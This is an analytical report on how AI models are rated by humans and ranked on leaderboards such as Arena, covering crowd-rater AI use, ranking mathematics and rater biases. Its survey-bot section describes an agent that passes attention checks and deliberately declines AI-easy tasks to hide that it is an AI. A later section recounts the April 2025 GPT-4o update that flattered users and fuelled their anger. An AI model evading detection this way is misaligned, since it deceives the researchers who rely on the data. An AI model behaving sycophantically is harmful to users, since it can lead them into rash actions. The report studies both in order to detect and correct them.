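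If raters earn £9 an hour, five extra minutes of checking add 75p to the cost of each rating. It may be cheaper to have a specialist write a reference answer once and give it to every rater. The raters in *Graders should cheat* (2025) had such references, and about five raters scored each pair of answers on a seven-step scale from −3 to 3. The researchers also gave AI judges various kinds of extra information, and the reference answer improved their grading most. References would probably help people too, since comparing a reply with a pharmacist's list of warnings takes much less knowledge than writing the list.

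Consider a common rating question: "How good is this health answer, from 1 to 10?" For the ibuprofen reply, an evaluator could replace it with three questions:

- **Accuracy**, for panel members with a browser and five minutes: "Open the page that the reply cites. Does it support what the reply says about ibuprofen? Yes, no, or the page does not say."
- **Safety**, for two pharmacists working separately: "Does the reply leave out a warning that you would give this patient? If so, write the warning."
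- **Usefulness**, for people who take blood pressure tablets: "After reading this reply, would you take ibuprofen, avoid it, ask a pharmacist first, or not know what to do?"

The developer can tell from each result what to fix. If the pharmacists are satisfied with the warning but a third of patients would take the ibuprofen anyway, the developer needs to make the warning clearer.

### Raters who use AI to answer

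All of this assumes that the raters do the judging themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged people for suspected AI use if they admitted to it or pasted outside text in a pattern that suggested it. This applied to 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The samples are small and no one could confirm who had used AI, but the gap is too large to be chance. Amazon has since decided to stop accepting new Mechanical Turk users from 30 July 2026, as Wright (2026) reports in *Amazon’s ‘Artificial Artificial Intelligence’ Is Being Eaten by AI*.

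*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure from a larger study on Prolific, in which about 9% of 928 participants submitted text they had apparently not typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so an evaluator who keeps only the raters with the most impressive answers may be selecting for AI use.

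Both studies looked at written answers, whereas a pairwise vote is a single click. A rater who asks a chatbot which response is better therefore leaves almost no trace, and the evaluator gets an AI's judgment instead of the human opinion they paid for. Asking raters to type a sentence explaining each vote gives the evaluator something to check, but it also gives raters more work to hand to a chatbot.

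Unusually fast completion may be a poor sign that a rater used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 64% named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. Although the difference was not statistically significant, it does not support removing only the fastest raters.

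### AI agents that complete whole surveys

An AI agent can also take a survey with no human involved. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one from OpenAI's o4-mini. The agent had an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI and hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language, so those tasks rarely exposed it as an AI.

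Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing one survey's checks is much easier than staying on a managed panel, which requires a verified identity and a credible history. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is sound. Westwood showed that an agent can pass the checks, but not how many agents actually take surveys.

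Estimates of how many online survey respondents are AI agents conflict. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform, and most of the flagged responses appeared to come from older, cruder bots. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6% to 41% of participants failed their AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from.

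The two teams used different tests, and both are open to question. Prolific funded the lower estimate and supplied the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed in a trial and flagged none of 124 people. That is a strong result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, and Westwood points out that outsiders cannot examine the tool. The higher estimate may count some careless people as agents. Its false-alarm rate of 2.4% comes from people tested in person, who probably paid more attention than people at home. Neither study rules out a serious problem on a badly run platform, so an evaluator should ask any supplier for its own figures and test a sample independently.

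### Which checks still work

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of detecting AI agents in surveys. In January and February 2026, nine kinds of agent each took the same survey 40 times. No single check detected all nine, and the automated-traffic service Cloudflare detected none.

| Check | What it caught |
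|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a clipped part of the page | Every run of the five agents that used a free browser extension; none of the other four |
| Log of attempts to paste | Every run of Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent; none of the other seven |
| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visit looks | Every run of Browser Use and Manus; 60% of GPT Agent's runs; 30% or fewer for the rest |
| Cloudflare | None |

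Together, the first three checks would have caught every run of every agent. But nobody had tuned these agents to evade the checks, and someone who reads the paper could. The checks also flag innocent people. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, so the researchers treated only repeated or suspicious pasting as evidence.

Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people better than timing or multiple-choice answers did. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), however, detectors did little better than chance on answers from agents. Both results can be right, because Rilla and colleagues compared the average agent with the average person, and averages can differ widely even when many individual answers look alike. Combining four behavioural cues across all of a respondent's answers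 raised detection from 0.61 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is accurate enough for choosing whom to investigate, but not for refusing someone's pay.

Simple measures can help reduce crowd workers' use of AI, but they have limits. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked to avoid AI showed signs of using it. This is weak evidence because the comparison group had only about four suspected users, but asking is easy. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful. At least 27% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

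### How payment affects ratings

Cheaper responses can cost more overall if fewer of them are usable. Gordon and colleagues found that panels run directly by the company that recruits the participants charged more per response than marketplaces that resell access to other panels, but cost less per response of acceptable quality. For example, if ratings cost £2.25 each and 90% are usable, each usable rating costs £2.50. If ratings cost £1.50 each and half are usable, each usable rating costs £3.

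Yupp, an American company, tried rewarding its raters partly with access to AI. From June 2025 it let the public use hundreds of models free and compare their answers. Users earned credits for their feedback and could spend them on more AI use. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that better feedback earned more credits. Yupp planned to sell the resulting evaluations to AI developers. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories, but on 31 March 2026 it announced it was closing because demand was too weak, according to iFeng's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

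The closure is weak evidence about the quality of the ratings, since a company can fail with good data. There is no good public evidence on whether the credits made users more careful, but they did attract people interested in the rewards. By 14 June 2025 an anonymous author had published *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), which told cryptocurrency enthusiasts how to look like valuable contributors and mentioned cashing out in digital currency. "Quality" is also hard to reward when the question is a matter of taste. Raters who are paid more for long explanations will write long ones, and raters who are paid for agreeing with the majority will try to guess its view.

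Prolific took a simpler approach in HUMAINE. It paid a flat hourly rate, used an AI model to spot low-effort messages, and removed fewer than 1.6% of participants, each after three warnings. An evaluator can also add a few pairs in which one answer is plainly worse and check whether raters notice. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a registered experiment with about 3,000 Prolific participants, may provide better evidence on pay. It runs until 31 December 2026.

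## Turning votes into a ranking

Once the raters have voted, the organiser has a list of wins, losses and ties between pairs of AI models. Ranking the models by their share of wins would favour those that mostly met weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for the strength of each opponent.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The formula gives every AI model one number, its rating, and assumes that its chance of winning depends only on how far its rating is from its opponent's. On the scale that Arena uses,

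chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes. The organiser chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If A's chance of winning each vote is p, the probability of 60 wins and 40 losses in a given order is p^60 × (1 − p)^40. This is highest when 60/p = 40/(1 − p), so p = 0.6. A's odds of winning are therefore 1.5 to 1, which gives it a rating lead of 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points.

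B also beats C in 60 of 100 votes, so C is another 70 points lower. Voters have never compared A with C, but the two gaps add up to about 141 points, which gives A a 69% chance of beating C. Multiplying the two odds of 1.5 to 1 gives the same answer, since odds of 2.25 to 1 are a 69% chance.

The votes determine only the gaps between ratings, so the organiser has to fix one rating. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena fixed the rating of an older open model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114. The ratings therefore don't measure absolute quality, and could stay the same even if every model became worse to the same degree.

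### When the prediction goes wrong

Even if the formula is right, 100 votes per pair leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% range for each 70-point gap runs from about 1 point to 140, and the range for A's chance of beating C runs from 56% to 80%.

The formula can also be wrong, because one number may not be enough to describe a model. Voters might prefer A to B for programming and B to C for clear explanations, but prefer C to A because C is brief. The formula's prediction for A against C can also fail if programmers cast the votes on A and B, and patients cast the votes on B and C.

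Suppose A and C then meet 100 times, and each wins 50. No set of ratings can match all three results. The fitted ratings instead make each model's expected total wins equal its actual total, which puts A 23 points ahead of B and 47 ahead of C.

| Pair | Share of votes won by the first | Share the fitted ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 53% |
| B against C | 60% | 53% |
| A against C | 50% | 57% |

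The published order would be A, B, C, and readers could not tell from it that the ratings fit all three pairs badly. An organiser can easily fix this by publishing each pair's win rate alongside the ranking.

### Why Arena stopped using chess ratings

Arena began with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo has the same formula for the chance of winning, but it updates the ratings after every game:

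new rating = old rating + k × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and k sets how far one game can move a rating. If two models both start at 1,000, with k at 32, and the first wins, the ratings become 1,016 and 984. If the second model wins the next game, it gains slightly more than 16 points because it had the lower rating. Each model has then won once, but the more recent winner is about three points ahead.

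Elo favours recent games, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. AI models do not change between releases, as Roland Daynauth of the University of Michigan points out in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. The order of the votes therefore should not affect their ratings, but under Elo it does. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying the same Arena votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. Arena switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, and Chiang and colleagues reported much more stable ratings.

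Bradley-Terry gives a year-old vote the same weight as yesterday's, which is a mistake if a company has changed a model but kept its name. Arena deals with this by rating dated versions separately. When it switched to Bradley-Terry, Arena rated two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1,106 and 1,112, but had noticed an unexplained drop in the performance of a third, newer version.

### Ties and uneven pairings

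The original formula does not account for ties. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. If model A wins 60 votes against model B, loses 20 and ties 20, it scores 70% and leads by 147 points. Arena's developers also suggested leaving ties out, which would give A 75% and a lead of 191 points. Both rules are defensible, but the choice matters because 27.5% of the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues analysed were ties or verdicts that both answers were bad. An evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results.

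Arena also compares some pairs of models far more often than others, favouring those for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, this reduced the number of votes needed from 6,800 to 4,400 when estimating win rates to a set precision. The reduction was small for the ratings themselves, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, uneven pairings would not bias the ratings. When it is only roughly right, the pairs with the most votes influence the ratings most. In the example above, suppose A and C meet 1,000 times instead of 100 and still split the votes evenly. A's lead over C falls from 47 points to 7, although A's win rate against each opponent is unchanged.

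To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues divide the weight of each vote by the probability of showing that pair. The 1,000 votes on A and C then count as 100, and the lead returns to 47 points. When every pair has equal weight, the order is the same as ranking the models by average win rate, a version of an old voting rule called the Borda count. But votes on rarely shown pairs count for more, so a few careless ones distort the ranking more. LMArena's open-source ranking code also includes reweighting for models with fewer votes.

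### How other ranking methods compare

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) applied four methods to 244,978 Arena match-ups between 57 models. One model had 954 match-ups and another had 30,416. The methods were Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko tracks how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain ranks models by how often imaginary walkers visit them when moving from model to model, usually towards the winner.

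They ran two tests. In the first, they took sets of three models where most voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether the ranking kept that order. In the second, they fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and scored its predictions for the rest using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Orders kept | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
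| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 0.82 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 |

Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo, despite its high prediction score, because its results depended heavily on the value of k and the order of the votes. On a smaller dataset, they twice averaged Elo scores over 10,000 random vote orders and got two different rankings. They recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven pairings, and Bradley-Terry for small or balanced ones.

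The case for Glicko over Bradley-Terry is weaker than it looks from the prediction scores. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's low score partly to its overestimating strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo. But an unweighted Bradley-Terry fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, so a large overestimate on votes from the same source is surprising. The overestimate may come from how the study implemented or scored the methods. On the smaller dataset, where 11 models were paired about equally often, all four methods scored 0.87 or 0.88. An evaluator who controls the pairings can therefore avoid most of the problem by giving every model a similar number of votes.

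### How large a gap has to be

A different sample of votes would have produced slightly different ratings, and a confidence interval shows by roughly how much. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap. The organiser draws votes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recomputes the ratings. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval. Chiang and colleagues chose a formula called the "sandwich" estimator, which remains valid in large samples even when Bradley-Terry does not describe the votes exactly. Both methods measure only random sampling error, not whether the voters are representative.

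*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first in the text ranking for the week ending 6 September 2026, with 1,507 points (±5). Claude Opus 4.6, at its high setting, was second with 1,505 (±4). A 2-point gap means that Fable 5 should win 50.3% of votes between the two models.

A win rate p can be distinguished from 50% only if the margin of error is smaller than p − 0.5. Without ties, this takes about (1.96 × 0.5 / (p − 0.5))² votes between the two models, or about 116,000 for this pair. Fable 5 had received only 27,189 votes against all its opponents.

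| Gap in points | Expected win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 70 | 59.9% | 100 |

These numbers are minimums. With exactly that many votes, an evaluator has only about an even chance of getting a clear result, and an 80% chance requires about twice as many. Votes comparing two models with the same other models also help to separate them, which is how Arena can rank models that have rarely been compared directly.

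Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" next to each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. By IT之家's rounded figures, five other models in the top ten had intervals reaching above 1,502, the bottom of Fable 5's, so Fable 5 could have been anywhere from first to sixth. The newly added Claude Fable 5.1, third with only 2,906 votes and a margin of 11 points, could have been anywhere from first to eleventh, or lower.

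Two models' ratings can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, because the margin of error for the difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 1,494 points, give or take 9, so its interval just overlapped Fable 5's. But the gap was 13 points, and if the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(5² + 9²), or about 10 points. An evaluator choosing between two models should compute the interval for the difference.

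### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Testing every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models' ratings, removed the votes with the largest effect, and recomputed the ratings exactly.

Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. One version of GPT-4 had narrowly led another, and both removed votes were losses by the second version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote affects a rating more when the result is further from the expected one. A loss by a model with a 90% chance of winning affects its rating nearly twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model.

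In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also tried reversing votes and adding new ones in seven datasets that Huang and colleagues had used, two of which were sports results.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader (Huang and colleagues) | Reversed to change the leader (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
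|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| Arena, text, with AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| Arena, images | about 29,850 | 28 | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 3 |

Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to remove 179 web development votes to change the leader, whereas Huang and colleagues had needed to remove only 18. Neither search was exhaustive, so the true minimums may be lower.

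These results are less alarming than they look because the two best teams in the basketball row were nearly level, as were the two versions of GPT-4. The lost votes were also the ones whose removal would do the most to change the result. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 Arena votes at random, the overall order barely changed. Even reversing the 30 most influential votes left about 99% of all pairs of models in the same order.

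The MT-Bench ranking was the hardest to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and carefully written questions made it more robust. But it also covered only six models, with a clear leader, and they found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on the gaps between models. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the ranking was robust because of the quality of the votes or the size of the lead.

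Oyarhoseini and colleagues then set a stricter test, in which a lower model had to overtake a higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. Across the datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average as overtaking alone. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd in the Arena text data, it took 19 removals instead of two. Nineteen is still a tiny share of the votes, so intervals do not guarantee that a ranking will withstand a few badly placed votes.

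Removing a whole model had a much larger effect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the Arena text data, along with its votes, 6.2% of the total. As a result, 28 other models changed position, one of them by ten places.

Huang and colleagues' check takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, so organisers can run it before publishing. If a handful of votes decides first place, the organiser should report a shared lead and examine those votes for signs of error or abuse. The organiser should not delete votes just because they are influential, since that would amount to choosing the winner.

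### One overall ranking or several

Arena's rankings can differ sharply between tasks. In IT之家's September figures, Claude Fable 5 was 14 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 (high setting) in the text ranking but 32 points behind it in web development. Both gaps were larger than their margins of error.

Jung and colleagues compared the overall order of models in the text ranking with their order on each topic, using a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The score was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage, but 0.70 for the visible part of websites and 0.60 for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

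Some of this variation is noise. The dataset has 53 models and 53 mid-level topics, so each model has only about 100 votes per topic on average. Its win rate in a topic is therefore uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. MiniMax-M1's record in mathematics is far too lopsided to be chance, but a difference of a few places in a topic's ranking usually means very little.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose the topics they care about, weight each one, read sample prompts and see the ranking recalculated. Suppose model A wins 58% of its votes on health and 45% on programming, while model B wins 50% on health and 55% on programming. If 90% of the votes are about programming and the rest are about health, B leads by 54.5% to 46.3%. For a clinic with 90% of its questions about health and the rest about programming, A leads by 56.7% to 50.5%.

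Ten people with experience of AI models tried the tool in 45-minute interviews. Jung and colleagues concluded that it made rankings more transparent and helped users relate them to their own needs. Interviews that short can't show whether the tool leads people to better models. The tool also lets users adjust the weights until their preferred model ranks first, so a team should agree on the weights before looking at the ranking.

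### How readers use rankings they distrust

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through a Canadian university and personal contacts. They report that all eight distrusted rankings but still used them as rough guides, or "weak priors", to narrow down the choice of models. Their own counts suggest a weaker conclusion, since five of the eight had known little or nothing about such rankings before the study and only three described using one to filter models.

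The evidence is clearer on what these researchers did instead. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations, and one estimated that 90% of their use came from recommendations. Many also tested models on their own tasks. After the interviewers explained the different kinds of ranking, all eight preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. Seven wanted to see costs, five wanted results by task, and four wanted to know who the voters were. Eight people are too few to represent a profession, but their requests are reasonable for anyone who has to choose a model.

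In the September ranking, Claude Fable 5 was 13 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, so voters should prefer it in about 52 of every 100 direct comparisons. But its price per million tokens, the fragments of text for which providers charge, was about 13 times as high. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same question, so the real difference in cost could be larger or smaller. A buyer could run both models on a few hundred of its own questions and compare the bills as well as the answers.

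## What sways raters besides quality

Raters may favour an answer for being longer, tidier, more cheerful or more flattering, regardless of its accuracy. Researchers look for these influences by checking whether answers with a given feature, such as a higher word count, win more often after allowing for the strength of the models that wrote them. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it can show that longer answers win more often but not that length is the reason.

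### Length and formatting

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, runs a chat app that sometimes asks users to choose between two answers. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Some of this gap may be due to quality rather than length, because better models may also write longer answers.

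*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, controlled for each model's strength. The table converts its estimates into the chance that an answer beats an otherwise equal rival when it has one standard deviation (a typical amount) more of one feature.

| Feature | Chance of winning, allowing for length and formatting | Chance of winning, allowing for formatting only |
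|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 56.2% | – |
| More lists | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| More headers | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| More bold type | 50.5% | 51.4% |

Lists seem to matter much less once length is accounted for, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found these effects fairly stable up to July 2025.

With a typical difference in length, the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning, so length is a poor guide to any single vote. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result, in which an AI annotator that favoured longer answers matched 57.1% of human choices in Arena data. But that typical difference is worth about 43 rating points, six times the gap between the top two models in Arena's text ranking in November 2026.

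Skimming is probably one reason voters are swayed by things besides quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's voting site, warns that some users may judge answers by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both carefully. Scale AI's users favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

### Tone and citations

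*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested models instructed to answer more or less assertively, with crowdworkers and experts marking the errors. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the experts, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. But telling a model to be less assertive also raised the share of answers marked as wrongly refusing from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals contain few facts to get wrong, which may partly explain why the gap was narrower for less assertive answers.

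Cheerful answers also tend to win more often. Arena had an AI model classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers usually lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect which models write cheerfully. When Arena adjusted its ranking for tone, emoji and formatting together, Grok-3 fell and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

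Raters seem to favor answers with more citations, even when the extra citations are irrelevant. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on 13 models that could search the web. When two answers differed by a typical number of citations, the one with more had about a 55% chance of winning. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had an AI system open the cited pages and judge whether each one supported the claim it was cited for. Extra supporting citations gave an answer a 57% chance of winning, and so did extra irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

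The AI system will have misjudged some citations, and the study did not test the effect of adding or removing them. Even so, the near-equality suggests that many voters never opened the links. An evaluator can reduce this problem by paying raters to open them.

### Agreement with the user and the GPT-4o update

People also like answers that agree with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2024 research in which matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

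In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

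Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests showed no cause for concern, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' apparent approval and released the model.

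OpenAI completed the release of a new version of GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to test for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to block a launch over such behaviour even when user metrics looked good.

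OpenAI had little reason to invent a failure of its own, so its account is good evidence that user approval can hide a serious fault. Users click thumbs-up just after reading something pleasant, before they have acted on it by, for example, starting a quarrel or quitting a job. The case for trusting the testers' instincts is weaker. OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every vague worry would release very little.

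### Adjusting ratings for style

LMSYS corrected for style by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only extra term, and on Arena's scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A − s × d) / 400))

Here d is the difference in length divided by the sum of the two lengths, rescaled so that a typical difference counts as 1. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02). The coefficient s is how many rating points a typical difference is worth. Lists, headers and bold type each have their own s and d.

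The organiser fits the ratings and the values of s together, again by maximum likelihood. This works because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, s goes up. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same proportion, the organiser could not use votes between those two models to separate A's strength from the effect of its longer answers.

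LMSYS's coefficient for length was 0.249, so s is about 43 points (0.249 × 400 / ln 10). If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, A leads by 70 points without any adjustment.

| A's answers compared with B's | A's adjusted lead | A's expected share of votes at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Longer by a typical amount | 27 points | 54% |
| The same length | 70 points | 60% |
| Shorter by a typical amount | 113 points | 66% |

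If A's answers become longer and win more votes only because of that, its ordinary rating rises and its adjusted rating stays put.

In August 2024 the adjustment left the top two models in place but moved several others a long way.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
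| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Scale AI's adjustment, which covers loading time as well as formatting, moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text.

### When length is a merit

The main objection to adjusting votes for length is that longer answers are often better. If a health chatbot adds a sentence warning a patient not to take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, the answer gets longer and deserves more votes. The adjustment attributes some of those votes to length and removes them. LMSYS acknowledged the problem, giving the example of a reasoning question where an answer that sets out its steps is both longer and more likely to be right.

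In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two answers was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Human raters picked the better answer 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer one would have been far more accurate. The study is an extreme case because its pairs were built to differ in quality, but adjusting its results for length would have removed nearly all the difference in quality along with the effect of length.

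Miroyan and colleagues found that length mattered about half as much when users wanted a single fact as it did across all prompts. If voters simply liked longer answers, length should matter about equally for every kind of question, so this suggests that they respond partly to how much detail a question needs. Removing the influence of length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research on AI models trained to predict human preferences, in which two methods of reducing that influence more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favour a longer answer.

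In medicine, however, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred AI answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with ratings of accuracy and other safety-critical qualities. This held for both short and long case descriptions. The extra length evidently did not consist mainly of useful warnings.

Whether to adjust for length therefore depends on the subject, and the votes alone are not enough to decide. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site left its new search ranking unadjusted because style affected votes differently there. Other corrections are easier to defend. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, found that users favoured the model on the left, and added a term to remove this effect. A model's position is unrelated to its quality, so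 correcting for it cannot hide a real difference in quality.

An organiser should publish both the ordinary ranking and the adjusted one. The ordinary ranking shows which model's answers people prefer as written, and the adjusted ranking estimates which they would prefer if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a buyer who plans to instruct a model to keep its answers short.

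### Arena's factuality ranking

On 14 July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that tries to measure accuracy directly. As Arena describes the method, it takes a random sample of the contests on its site and extracts each claim that someone could check on the web. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena corrects these estimates using claims it has already established as true or false. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

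Arena then fits one rating per model to the votes and the factual comparisons together. Apart from a small technical penalty, it chooses the ratings that minimise

total error = 0.75 × error in predicting votes + 0.25 × error in predicting factual comparisons

By launch, Arena had checked more than two million claims. Answers in ordinary chat contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. Answers from the search ranking contained nearly ten, and 89% were true. Claims were slightly more likely to be true when models could search, but the average answer contained about one false claim, compared with about two-thirds of one in ordinary chat.

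Most of the models voters liked best lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 dropped sharply. Newer models were not always more accurate. The Gemini 2.5 series, for example, was still Google's most factual. Across all models, accuracy and popularity were only weakly related, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

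The method favours answers that say little. An answer with nine true claims and one false one loses the factual comparison to an answer with a single true claim. A model that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful opponent and beats an untruthful one. Accuracy gets only a quarter of the weight because Arena relies on the votes to penalise unhelpful answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the checking is pedantic, and that people would prefer a short answer with no errors only when the stakes are extremely high.

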